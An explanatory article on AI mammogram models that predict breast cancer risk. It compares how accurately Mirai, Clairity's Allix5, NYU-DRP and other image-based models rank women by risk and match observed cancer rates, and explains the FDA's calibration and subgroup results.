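Five years is short for some decisions, such as whether to take a preventive drug. In May 2026 Mikael Eriksson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and colleagues published a model that predicts risk over ten years. It uses the four standard 2D views and the woman's age, according to epocrates' *AI mammogram risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026). The team used an ensemble, which combines the results of several models.

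They trained it on 7,603 women from KARMA, a Swedish screening study, and tested it on 2,959 other women from KARMA and 5,737 from Olmsted County in Minnesota, according to DenseBreast-info's *New Paper*. Of the 8,696 women in the test groups, 1,633 (almost 19%) developed breast cancer. This is far above the normal rate because the researchers included extra women with cancer to make the test more precise. They allowed for this when estimating the average ten-year risk, which was 3.1% in the Swedish group and 3.8% in the Minnesota group.

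The table compares the new model with Mirai. The AUCs are for invasive cancer over ten years and come from AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk*. The other rows come from DenseBreast-info.

| Measure | Ten-year model | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Sweden | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| AUC, Minnesota | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Share of later cancers among the 10% of women with the highest scores, Sweden | 33% | 24% |
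| Same share, Minnesota | 30% | 23% |

DenseBreast-info reports a slightly higher AUC of 0.66 for Mirai in Sweden, which would still be well below the new model's. The new model's percentages were also accurate on average. In both groups, it predicted 99% as many cancers as occurred.

The comparison favours the new model in two ways. Eriksson's team built it for a ten-year horizon, while Mirai predicts only five years ahead, and the Swedish test used women from the same screening study as the training data. The second advantage does not explain the results in Minnesota, where the gap was about as large. The new model also did better than Mirai among 1,614 women in Atlanta, who had shorter follow-up.

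Most of the women in the two main tests were of European ancestry, and Eriksson and colleagues call for tests in more diverse populations before clinical use. In Minnesota the AUC was 0.70 for white women and 0.67 for others. In Atlanta, where more than 40% of the women were Black, it was about 0.70 for both groups.

### Which features of the image may carry risk

Breast density is the best-known feature, but the percentage of dense tissue doesn't show how that tissue is arranged. Two women can each have 40% dense tissue, one with a solid white area behind the nipple and the other with fine white strands throughout the breast. Researchers call this arrangement texture. Epocrates describes a study of more than 226,000 women in which one score that summarises texture was about as strongly linked to cancer in Black, East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous women as in white women.

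Calcifications and masses can help predict breast cancer even when they look harmless to a radiologist. The review *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that in an earlier study of KARMA women, a three-year model using density, age and body mass index had an AUC of 0.63. Adding family history and hormone therapy raised it only to 0.64, but then adding measures of calcifications and masses from detection software raised it to 0.71. Some of that gain may have come from small tumours that were already present.

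Asymmetry is a difference between the left and right breasts. A woman's two breasts usually have similar tissue, so a pattern on one side only may be a sign of change. *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* explains that iCAD's ProFound AI Risk uses density, calcifications, masses, the asymmetry of these features, and age. RadNet now owns that product, so DeepHealth has access to a model built on named features as well as to the newer approach, in which a network finds features itself. It is unknown which approach Mammo Risk uses.

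### How far researchers can tell what a network uses

When a model has named inputs, a researcher can see how much each one adds to a woman's score. Mirai doesn't divide the mammogram into named inputs, but Yala and colleagues did calculate how strongly the mammogram and each questionnaire answer influenced its predictions. The mammogram scored 2.19 on average, while the most influential questionnaire answer, whether the woman had a BRCA mutation, scored 0.07.

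This fits the finding that Mirai ranks women about as well without real questionnaire answers. But BRCA mutations are rare, so the effect is probably much larger than the average for the few women who have one. The measurement also treats the mammogram as a single input, so it does not separate the effects of density, texture and anything else in the picture.

Another approach is to build a simpler model that can use only one kind of information. *AsymMirai* (2024) does this for asymmetry by comparing matching areas of the left and right breasts. The model records where each difference is, so a researcher can see which area raised the score. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the model's AUCs were comparable to Mirai's.

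That result suggests that differences between the breasts carry much of the information needed to predict risk. It does not prove that Mirai relies on them, because two models can rank women equally well using different features. Density, texture and asymmetry also overlap, since a dense area on one side changes all three.

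## How accuracy is measured, and the results the FDA accepted for the first product

Researchers can compare a network's predictions with what later happened to a large group of women, whichever mammogram features the network uses. They check how well it ranks the women by risk (discrimination) and how closely its predicted percentages match the actual cancer rates (calibration).

DeepHealth has published neither measure for Mammo Risk. The fullest public results for a product of this type are Clairity's for Allix5. They show what the FDA has accepted, but they are not evidence of Mammo Risk's accuracy.

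### Discrimination

Suppose a model estimates seven women's five-year risk of breast cancer. Two women, who scored 3.9% and 2.2%, later develop cancer. The other five, who scored 0.9%, 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.6% and 4.3%, do not. Pairing each woman who developed cancer with each who did not gives ten pairs. The woman with 3.9% scored higher than four of the healthy women, and the woman with 2.2% scored higher than three. The model put seven of the ten pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.70.

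The AUC depends on which women are in the study as well as on the model. Mitchell Gail, the statistician behind the Gail model, gives an example in *Choosing Breast Cancer Risk Models*. One study recruited women from high-risk clinics and affected families, and 6.83% of them carried a BRCA mutation. A model that used only BRCA status would have an AUC above 0.7 in that group. In the general population, where such mutations are rare, the same model would have an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

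Age has a similar effect. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a model gets some pairs right just by giving a 70-year-old a higher score than a 42-year-old. A group of 54-year-olds would be harder to rank. A model with an AUC of 0.70 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than a model with an AUC of 0.64 in another.

### Calibration

The simplest check of calibration is to divide the number of cancers observed by the number the model predicted. A result near 1 is good, below 1 means the model predicted too many cancers, and above 1 means too few.

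In a hypothetical example, 25 of 1,000 women develop cancer within five years. Five are among the 500 women in group A, and 20 are among the 500 in group B. The table shows how four invented models would perform. Pairs with equal scores count as half right.

| Model | Risk given to group A | Risk given to group B | Cancers predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25 | 0.50 |
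| Correct | 1% | 4% | 25 | 0.65 |
| Three times too high | 3% | 12% | 75 | 0.65 |
| Reversed | 4% | 1% | 25 | 0.35 |

The first model predicts the right number of cancers but gives no information about any individual woman's risk. The third ranks women as well as the correct model does, but a doctor who relied on its percentages would badly overtreat them. The reversed model also predicts the right total, although its percentage is wrong for every woman. Researchers therefore usually sort women into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compare predictions with outcomes in each group. The FDA's order for this type of device requires companies to check the agreement between predictions and outcomes across the range of expected risks.

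*Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) compared Mirai with three clinical models on the same 12,308 women at the Mayo Clinic, 250 of whom developed breast cancer within five years. Mirai ranked the women by risk better than the clinical models did, or about as well as the best of them. Its concordance index, which is closely related to the AUC, was 0.71, against 0.59 to 0.68 for the clinical models. It also predicted close to the right number of cancers overall, with an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.96. But the two measures can diverge. For invasive cancer alone the ratio was 0.68, so Mirai predicted almost one and a half times as many invasive cancers as occurred.

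Most of that error arises because the percentage includes noninvasive cancers. Only 176 of the 250 cancers (70%) were invasive, meaning that they had grown beyond the ducts or lobules where they started. If a prediction fits all cancers with a ratio of 0.96, its ratio for invasive cancers will be about 0.96 × 176/250, or 0.68. By contrast, the clinical models were close for invasive cancer, with ratios of 0.86 to 0.99, but the Gail model's ratio for all cancers was 1.22. A doctor who compares a Mirai percentage with a Gail percentage is comparing the risk of any breast cancer with the risk of invasive breast cancer.

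Mirai also overestimated the risk of any breast cancer in roughly the lower-risk half of the women. The good overall ratio had hidden this error, which definitions do not explain as easily.

### How Clairity tested Allix5

Clairity's main test used 77,511 screening exams from 44,112 women, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. An Emory University hospital in Atlanta provided 38% of the exams. The rest came from four clinics, two in the Fort Worth area of Texas and two belonging to the University of California, Davis. About 45% of the exams were from White women, 37% from Black women and 7% from Asian women. Hispanic women, who could be of any race, accounted for 10%.

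Of these exams, 1,723 (2.2%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years. Probably fewer women than that had cancer, because many women had more than one exam in the data and the same cancer could be counted for each exam.

For many other exams the outcome was uncertain, so Clairity used an estimated probability of cancer. These were exams of women who stopped attending screening and of some who were diagnosed after the five-year mark. Suppose a woman had her first mammogram in 2014, a clear one in 2017 and a cancer diagnosis in 2020. Her cancer was found more than five years after the first exam, but it could have started undetected before the five-year mark, since she had no mammogram between 2017 and 2020. If her estimated probability was 0.4, the first exam counted as 0.4 of a cancer and 0.6 of a healthy outcome in the AUC.

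This method makes the "observed" cancer rate partly an estimate. The observed rates that the FDA published for the ten risk groups average about 3.2%, but only 2.2% of exams had a recorded diagnosis. Nearly a third of the cancer in the comparison was therefore inferred statistically for women whose follow-up was incomplete.

### The goal of 0.64 and the result of 0.70

Before the test, Clairity set an AUC goal of 0.64, based on published results for older models. One source was a study of 35,921 women, mostly White, who had mammograms at Newton-Wellesley Hospital in Massachusetts. In Gail's summary of that study, the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.64, and the Gail model was one of two that reached 0.64. Clairity's goal was therefore about equal to the best questionnaire-based result in that group.

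To pass, Allix5 needed an AUC higher than 0.64 by more than chance could explain. Its AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.69 to 0.72. The whole interval was above 0.64, so Allix5 met the goal.

Clairity then repeated the analysis without current cancers, which it defined as cancers confirmed by biopsy within 90 days of a mammogram that the radiologist had marked for follow-up. This removed 439 exams, which were 0.6% of the total but about a quarter of the exams that preceded a cancer. The AUC fell to 0.66. Cancers already visible on the mammogram are generally easier for software to score highly than cancers that appear years later.

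The FDA's summary gives the interval for this second result as 0.66 to 0.68. An interval doesn't usually start at the estimate itself, so this may be due to rounding or a typo. Among women without implants, who had 98% of the same exams, the interval was 0.65 to 0.68. With either lower bound, Allix5 met the goal again, but by a much smaller margin.

The second result matters more to someone like Ruth, whose radiologist found nothing suspicious. The FDA noted that the benefits and harms of a risk score fall mostly on women like her, since a woman with a suspicious finding gets more tests regardless of her score.

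### Predicted and observed risk, tenth by tenth

The table gives the FDA's published calibration results. Each row is a tenth of the exams, from the lowest scores to the highest.

| Tenth | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 1.19% | 1.14% | 1.08% |
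| 3 | 1.41% | 1.32% | 1.41% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 1.68% | 1.85% | 1.68% | 1.80% |
| 5 | 1.99% | 2.54% | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| 6 | 2.33% | 2.72% | 2.32% | 2.37% |
| 7 | 2.91% | 3.20% | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| 8 | 3.63% | 4.31% | 3.61% | 3.75% |
| 9 | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| 10 | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

With every exam included, the predicted percentages were close to the observed ones. The largest gap was about 0.7 percentage points, in the eighth of the ten risk groups, and the prediction for the highest-risk group was almost exactly right.

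When current cancers were excluded, the predicted and observed rates were still within 0.4 percentage points of each other in nine of the ten groups. In the tenth of women with the highest scores, however, the software predicted a rate of 8.65% and the observed rate was 5.73%. The confidence interval for this gap of 2.92 points was 2.29 to 3.55, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Despite this error, Allix5 passed the formal calibration test. Clairity had set a tolerance for each tenth in advance. The test squares the gap between predicted and observed risk in each tenth, divides it by a measure of statistical uncertainty, and adds up the ten results. The software passes if the total is clearly lower than expected if every tenth were off by the full tolerance.

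For all exams, the total was 21.7, whereas gaps at the limit would have produced about 131 on average. With current cancers excluded, it was 95.3, against about 142, which was low enough to pass (a p-value of 0.017 against a maximum of 0.025). The published intervals imply that the top tenth alone contributed about 82 of the 95 points. The test combines all ten groups, so good predictions for the other nine offset a large error in the group doctors would worry about most.

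This error is the reason for the warning about scores above 5%. The label adds that overestimation is a particular concern above 10%. The FDA's defence is that a woman at high risk would get the same advice anyway. The average figures are consistent with this, since even the observed 5.73% is well above the usual thresholds of 1.7% and 3%.

The defence is weaker for decisions that depend on the size of the risk. Tamoxifen, for example, lowers the chance of breast cancer but has serious side effects, and Gail describes a 60-year-old who might reasonably decline it because the harms outweigh the benefit. A woman might accept a drug if she believes her risk is 8.65% but refuse it if she believes her risk is 5.73%.

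Accuracy near the thresholds affects many more women. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, now uses a five-year risk of 1.7% from AI mammogram analysis as a threshold for increased risk in its guidelines, according to AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*. The fourth-lowest tenth of Allix5 scores in Clairity's test averaged 1.68%, so roughly two-thirds of the exams must have scored above 1.7%.

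*Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* reports that another image-based model, tested in British Columbia, put only 22.5% of women above 1.7%. The model's developers had adjusted its percentages to match US cancer rates from 2016. The difference is probably due to both the women tested and the way each developer set the percentages. It suggests that whether a woman is above or below 1.7% could depend on which product her clinic uses.

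### Results for different groups of women

The FDA's summary also breaks the results down by race and ethnicity, age, breast density and implants. In the table below, the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, and "Shown" means the group passed the calibration test.

| Group | AUC, all exams | AUC, without current cancers | Calibration, all exams | Calibration, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
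| Asian | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Black | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) | 0.63 (0.59–0.66) | Shown | Not shown |
| Hispanic | 0.70 (0.64–0.75) | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | Shown | Not shown |
| White | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | Shown | Shown |
| Under 50 | 0.68 (0.66–0.72) | 0.64 (0.60–0.67) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 50 to 64 | 0.69 (0.67–0.71) | 0.65 (0.63–0.68) | Shown | Not shown |
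| 65 and over | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | 0.64 (0.61–0.66) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dense breasts | 0.69 (0.67–0.71) | 0.65 (0.62–0.67) | Shown | Not shown |
| Non-dense breasts | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) | Shown | Not shown |
| Breast implants | 0.73 (0.59–0.87) | 0.63 (0.49–0.76) | Not shown | Not shown |

The FDA concluded from the results for all exams that Allix5 had acceptable discrimination in every group except women with implants. When exams with current cancers are excluded, the intervals for Black, Asian and Hispanic women, for all three age groups and for women with dense breasts start below the 0.64 goal, so Allix5 did not clearly meet the goal in those groups.

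Calibration weakened even more when current cancers were excluded. With all exams included, four groups failed to show adequate calibration: Asian women, women under 50, women 65 and over, and women with implants. Without current cancers, White women were the only group in the table that passed. Calibration was also adequate for women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, the newer of the two Hologic machines, but not for those scanned on the older Lorad Selenia.

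A failed test means that Clairity did not show the percentages were right, though they may still be. A small group can fail simply because it has too little data. For women with implants, the interval for the AUC ranges from slightly better than guessing to excellent. The FDA also points out that some groups will fail by chance when a study tests so many.

A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for Black women's result. After current cancers were removed, Black women had 536 exams that preceded a cancer, not many fewer than the 591 from White women, who passed. Black women's total on the calibration test was 61, close to the average of about 60 that gaps at the limit of the tolerance would have produced.

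### The gap between Black and White women

Allix5 ranked Black women by risk less accurately than White women, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.73. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding current cancers leaves a similar gap, 0.63 against 0.68, though the intervals meet at 0.66.

Clairity has presented fairness as a reason to replace the older models. Its founder, Constance Lehman, told AuntMinnie that Clairity was making sure its data represented the patients who would use the software. In the FDA's table of training data, though, Black women had about 21,000 of roughly 366,000 exams, or 6%. Race was unknown for another 30%, so the true share may be higher. Black women had 37% of the exams in the test.

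Training data may explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown this. Differences between clinics could also contribute. The FDA's summary lists a comparison by clinic among those planned but doesn't give results for each clinic.

Other models show gaps in the same direction. In a test at Emory, Mirai flagged 40.0% of the White women who developed cancer and 33.9% of the Black women who did, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, which calls these figures similar. Among women who stayed healthy, Mirai wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of Black women than of White women. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, a clinical model that predicts only advanced breast cancer had an AUC of 0.65 for Black women and 0.68 for White women. Leaving race out of its inputs hardly changed either figure.

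Allix5 may still be the best option available to a Black woman, because a questionnaire could rank her risk even less accurately, but Clairity did not compare the two in its test.

### How steady the scores are

To make the artificial alterations in its first reproducibility test realistic, Clairity measured how repeat mammograms differed in 1,046 women at three US institutions.

Half of the alterations changed the score by 0.2 percentage points or less, but the average change was 0.8 points because a minority of scores changed much more. These were probably mostly high scores, since the same proportional change is larger in points when the score is 10% than when it is 1%.

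In the second test, which swapped one image for another from the same exam, Clairity used 600 images of each of the four views. Agreement between the scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 depending on the view, where 1 is perfect agreement. Clairity needed at least 0.75. Consistent scores help a clinic follow a woman's risk over several years, but they can still be consistently wrong.

### Is this better than a questionnaire?

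The FDA argued that Allix5 improves on the Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick models because it ranks women by risk more accurately, avoids errors in what patients report, works in women with dense breasts and is less prone to racial bias.

The claim about ranking is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. It compares Allix5's AUC of 0.70 with a goal taken from studies of other women, and AUC can vary a good deal between populations.

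After the FDA's decision, Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study of questionnaires, *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium*. It tested five established models on almost 1.6 million women from 21 studies in North America, Europe and Australia. After adjustment for age, the average AUCs were only 0.57 to 0.58. Allix5's AUCs within each age group, excluding current cancers, were 0.64 to 0.65. This is the fairest comparison the published figures allow, and it favours the software by a useful margin. It is imperfect because age can still help rank women within a band as wide as 50 to 64, and because the study left breast density out of the older models.

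Studies that compare both kinds of model on the same women find a smaller advantage for AI. *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* covered women whose 2016 mammograms showed no visible cancer. The clinical model came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, and uses age, race or ethnicity, breast density, family history and past biopsies. Its AUC was 0.61, while five AI algorithms scored between 0.63 and 0.67, according to HealthDay's *Mammographic AI Algorithms Improve Breast Cancer Prediction*. Combining the clinical model with AI raised the AUC to between 0.66 and 0.68. The women's histories therefore added a little information that the AI had not drawn from the images, which gives clinics a reason to keep collecting them.

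The argument about patient errors is sound, although the way the technologist takes the picture can introduce errors of its own.

The FDA noted that most older models ignore breast density. Later results suggest that Clairity's score captures much more than density does. *Image-Only AI Model Outperforms Breast Density*, in The ASCO Post, describes a study in which adjusting for density barely changed the link between a high score and later cancer. That finding concerns how well the score ranks women by risk. The FDA's data did not show calibration, meaning that predicted risk matches observed risk, for women with dense breasts once current cancers were removed, though the result was close (a p-value of 0.048 against the required 0.025).

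The claim about racial bias is the weakest. The FDA cited earlier studies in which the older models performed worse for Black, Asian and Hispanic women. But Brantley and colleagues found no appreciable difference in performance by race across their 21 studies, and calibration improved when they used each racial group's cancer rates. Allix5 itself has a clear gap in performance between racial groups.

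Both kinds of model overestimate risk at the high end of their predictions. Brantley and colleagues found this common among women whose predicted risk was above 3%.

An AUC between 0.65 and 0.70 is more useful for some decisions than for others. Gail argues that even modestly accurate models are useful in counselling, for example to help a 40-year-old decide whether to start screening early. He thinks a model should be more accurate if it will be used to ration a scarce service or to tell some women that they need no mammograms. Allix5 would not be accurate enough for those uses, because in Clairity's test, with current cancers excluded, about 27% of the cancers arose among the half of exams with the lowest scores.

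## What 3D images add to the prediction

Clairity tested Allix5 only on 2D mammograms, so its results cannot show whether the extra detail in a 3D mammogram improves risk prediction. A New York University team published the most direct comparison in August 2026, and it suggests that 3D images improve prediction only slightly.

### Why software for 2D images cannot simply read 3D ones

A model like Mirai takes four 2D images as input, one for each standard view. In a 3D mammogram, each view is a stack of slices, usually about a millimetre apart, so a breast compressed to six centimetres produces about 60 slices per view and 240 in all. At the resolution Krasnova and colleagues used, those slices would contain about 800 million pixels, compared with 14 million in the four 2D images.

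A developer could run a 2D model on every slice, but would then have to combine 240 predictions. Those predictions might also be wrong, because a slice lacks most of the overlapping tissue found in the 2D mammograms the model was trained on.

The images also differ between manufacturers. Some machines move the X-ray tube through about 15 degrees and others through as much as 50, and each company has its own software for computing the slices. Each company also decides how strongly to sharpen edges or brighten calcium deposits in the synthetic 2D images for the radiologist. A model trained on one company's images could overestimate risk on another's because of how they were sharpened.

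Even with 2D images, a risk model may predict less accurately when the images come from a different maker's machines than those it was developed on. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, Mirai had a concordance index of 0.63 on images from Hologic machines, the make it was developed on, and 0.55 on images from IMS machines. The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance.

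Developers have also had fewer old 3D mammograms to train models on. The FDA approved 3D mammography for screening only in 2011, and a woman scanned in 2022 will not have five years of follow-up until 2027. The shortage is easing at large hospitals. The 3D model in *Towards Early Detection*, from Mass General Brigham in Boston, was trained on about 5,500 exams followed by cancer within five years, slightly more than Mirai.

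### How models deal with the slices

The Boston team processed each slice separately. They shrank it to 518 by 518 pixels, about a thirteenth as many as Krasnova and colleagues kept, and passed it through DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had trained on ordinary pictures. DINOv2 divides a slice into 1,369 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. For each of those numbers, the team calculated the average, spread, minimum and maximum across the patches and slices of a view. A final layer turned these summaries into a risk for each year.

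This method needs little computing because the team trained only the final layer. However, the summaries do not record where in the breast a pattern was, and the average can obscure small features. A cluster of calcium deposits in a few patches hardly changes an average over 80,000 patches, though it can change the maximum. Adding the spread, minimum and maximum to the average raised the five-year AUC slightly, from 0.794 to 0.800.

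A developer can instead merge neighbouring slices into thicker slabs. Six-millimetre slabs would reduce 60 images to ten, and a cluster that spans several slices would appear in one image. But merging would also bring back some of the tissue overlap that 3D imaging removes.

Using one synthetic 2D image per view reduces the 3D data further. A 2D model then needs only some retraining, which is how researchers at Washington University in St. Louis adapted theirs. But the model gets only the information that the manufacturer's software kept when it combined the 3D slices into one image.

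The most ambitious option is to analyse the whole volume with a network whose filters are small cubes instead of squares. This network can detect how a strand of tissue continues from one slice to the next, but it needs much more memory and probably more training data.

Averaging over the slices of a 3D exam may be enough to measure breast density. *Breast density analysis of digital breast tomosynthesis* (Heine, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) applied a 2D density tool to 3D exams from 426 matched pairs of women with and without breast cancer. Averaging density over the slices gave the same odds ratio for cancer, 1.43, as a measure based on the whole volume. Density is an overall amount, but texture and asymmetry depend on where the tissue is, so the result may not apply to them.

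### A five-year model from single 3D exams

The Boston model's five-year AUC of 0.80 came from a test on 498 exams that preceded a cancer and 21,101 that did not. The team excluded exams taken less than six months before a diagnosis. Yala and colleagues reported a lower AUC of 0.76 for Mirai, but the Boston team did not run Mirai on the same exams and describes the two models' performance as comparable.

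The team also calls the model robust across density groups, although its five-year AUC fell from 0.87 for women with the fattiest breasts to 0.72 for those with extremely dense breasts. Both figures are uncertain because only six women in the first group and 16 in the second developed cancer. More than 80% of the women in the dataset were White. Every exam came from one Hologic system, so the model's accuracy on other makers' images is unknown.

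### The 2026 study of repeated 3D mammograms

The New York team tested 2D and 3D models on the same women. Its model, NYU-DRP, estimates risk over two to five years from a woman's current and earlier 3D mammograms, her age and her breast density. AuntMinnie reports that the study included 313,335 exams taken from 161,077 women between 2016 and 2020. The women's average age was 58.5.

The researchers set aside 34,570 exams for testing. They compared NYU-DRP with a version that used only one 3D exam and with Mirai, which analysed 2D images taken on the same day. In a smaller group of 432 women, they also compared NYU-DRP with the Tyrer-Cuzick questionnaire. They matched the half of this group who developed cancer with women of similar age and background who did not.

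| Test group | Model | Five-year AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | NYU-DRP, repeated 3D exams | 0.72 |
| Main test | One 3D exam | 0.71 |
| Main test | Mirai, one 2D exam | 0.69 |
| Matched group | NYU-DRP, repeated 3D exams | 0.68 |
| Matched group | Tyrer-Cuzick | 0.56 |

The differences were statistically significant but small enough for rounding and revisions to matter. A release from NYU Langone, the health system where the women had their mammograms, gives 0.70 for one 3D exam and 0.68 for Mirai.

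The gain of about 0.02 from Mirai to the single-exam 3D model may not all come from the 3D images. The New York researchers trained their model on exams from their own hospitals, while Mirai was trained on older exams from Boston. A fairer test would be to train the same network twice, once on 2D images and once on 3D images.

The further gain of about 0.01 came from adding earlier exams, which 2D models can also use. In *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*, a model that combined repeated 2D mammograms with traditional risk factors did better than models that used a single exam. A clinic with a long archive of 2D mammograms might therefore get a similar benefit without 3D images.

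### Does a gain of this size matter?

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 250 of them develop breast cancer within five years. A clinic offers extra screening to the women with the highest scores, using a cut-off that includes 975 (10%) of those who don't develop cancer. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 means the clinic also includes about 70 of the 250 women who develop cancer. An AUC of 0.71 raises that to about 77, and an AUC of 0.72 to about 81.

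Eleven more women in 10,000 is a real benefit if the 3D images already exist and extra screening helps those women. But using the images would rarely change the advice for any one woman, and about two-thirds of the women who later developed cancer would still fall below the cut-off.

Choosing between 2D and 3D software matters much less than choosing either over a questionnaire. In the matched group, NYU-DRP's AUC was 0.12 higher than Tyrer-Cuzick's. Matching removes most of the predictive value of age, which is probably why NYU-DRP's AUC was lower there than in the main test.

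A small loss of accuracy would be acceptable to a clinic that takes only 3D mammograms, because it could not otherwise use image-based risk prediction.

### Women with extremely dense breasts

The New York study also found that many women with extremely dense breasts had a low risk of cancer. NYU-DRP classified 39.7% of the 1,877 women in this group as average risk, and 0.8% of those developed cancer within five years. A doctor who considered only density might have offered all of them supplemental screening.

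The percentages imply about 745 women and six cancers. With so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.8%, so the result is promising but too uncertain to justify withholding extra screening. A risk score also cannot reveal a tumour hidden by dense tissue.

At the other extreme, the model classified 14.8% of 2,605 exams of women with fatty breasts as high risk, and cancer followed 2.6% of those high-risk exams, about three times the rate in the first group. But NYU Langone puts the rate among all women in the study at just under 3%, so the "high-risk" women with fatty breasts may not have had a higher risk than the average participant.

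The study used images from one health system, all taken on Hologic machines. NYU Langone lists public grants and charitable funds as the study's sources of funding. It lists no imaging company. The researchers plan to test the model at other hospitals and on other manufacturers' machines, and to follow women after calculating their risk scores.

### The Karolinska and iCAD model of 2022

The 3D version of iCAD's ProFound AI Risk, which RadNet now owns, has a higher published AUC than any of these models. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute developed it with iCAD. The study reporting this AUC covered 154,200 women who had 3D screening at four US sites between 2014 and 2019, according to Imaging Technology News (2022). The AUC was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.85) for cancers found within about a year of a mammogram that looked normal or benign.

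The researchers used data from 805 women with cancer and a random sample of 5,173 healthy women, far fewer than 154,200 (HealthDay, 2022). They developed and tested the model with women from the same screening sites, so the result does not show how well it would work elsewhere.

iCAD's release said that 14% of the women had an "almost 20-fold higher risk" than the general risk population. That cannot mean 20 times the average risk of all women screened, because 14% of the women would then account for 280% of the cancers. The high-risk group included 58% of stage I cancers and 76% of those at stage II or later, which implies four to five times the average risk. The figure of 20 probably compares them with a group at lower risk.

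iCAD's white paper *Estimating the Likelihood of Near-Term Breast Cancer using ProFound AI® Risk* describes a model trained on 563 cancers and tested on 240 others, using images from three manufacturers' 3D machines. The model relied partly on iCAD's detection software. The review *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* warns that features designed to detect cancer may not capture everything in an image that predicts it.

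The white paper's comparison of the 3D and 2D versions is weak evidence for the value of 3D images. The 3D version had an AUC of 0.80, which the paper presents as 0.07 better than the 2D version's 0.73. But the 3D version predicted cancers over one year and the 2D version over two, in different women.

Commercial interests may also have influenced the study. Several of its authors had a patent on assessing breast cancer risk from images and had licensed it to iCAD (Medical Xpress, 2022).

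### Why a one-year result does not apply to five years

A five-year AUC includes both cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, which have often left some trace on the image, and cancers diagnosed in the fifth year, which may not have started when the image was taken.

In an invented example, 250 women develop cancer within five years, 50 of them in the first year. If a model's AUC is 0.82 for those 50 and 0.66 for the other 200, its five-year AUC is (50 × 0.82 + 200 × 0.66) / 250, or about 0.69. The same model therefore looks much more accurate when it is judged on first-year cancers alone.

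Published results for 2D models usually show a fall in the first years, but its size varies. The first two rows of the table give results for Mirai from *A new Time-decay Radiomics Integrated Network (TRINet)* (2024), the first from an earlier publication and the second from a new test on other data. The third row is the model in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, and the last is the Boston 3D model.

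| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, earlier results | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Mirai, new test | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Another 2D model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Boston 3D model | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The Boston model's AUC rose with time instead. One possible reason is that its one-year figure rests on only 24 exams that preceded a cancer, partly because the team excluded diagnoses in the first six months. Another is that the model may have separated some women by the date of the exam instead of their risk, if the appearance of the images changed over the years. A healthy woman counted in the five-year result only if she had five years of follow-up, so her exam had to be fairly old, while exams that preceded a cancer could be more recent. The team does not report checking whether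 this happened.

Multiplying the percentages does not give a reliable five-year risk either. According to iCAD's white paper, about 9.8 in 1,000 women in the high-risk group would be diagnosed within a year. Multiplying by five gives 4.9%, but that assumes the risk stays equally high. If the software mainly finds women whose tumours are about to become visible, the rate should fall after the first year. iCAD offered one-, two- and three-year versions of its score, but no five-year version.

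A short-term model can still help predict cancer in later years. The ASCO Post's *Extended Performance of an Image-Based Short-Term Risk Model for Predicting Breast Cancer* describes a ten-year Swedish study in which such a model predicted cancer better than a model based on lifestyle and family history. If DeepHealth built Mammo Risk from iCAD's technology, that technology could therefore have been a reasonable starting point.

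### The evidence for the Washington University model

The Washington University researchers whose work led to Lunit's INSIGHT Risk first built a model for 2D mammograms. They trained it on 10,126 women, 505 of whom developed cancer, according to *Investigating the relationship between breast cancer risk factors and an AI-generated mammographic texture feature*. The model had a five-year AUC of 0.74 among 15,885 women in a dataset from Emory University.

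*Deriving a mammogram-based risk score from screening digital breast tomosynthesis* (2024) describes how the researchers then adapted a model to synthetic 2D images made from 3D mammograms. They used data from 5,066 women in their own screening programme in St. Louis, 105 of whom developed cancer, and tested the model on 7,017 women from Emory. The Emory test included 111 cancers diagnosed more than six months after the mammogram. The AUC was 0.75 in St. Louis and 0.72 at Emory, compared with 0.56 for Tyrer-Cuzick.

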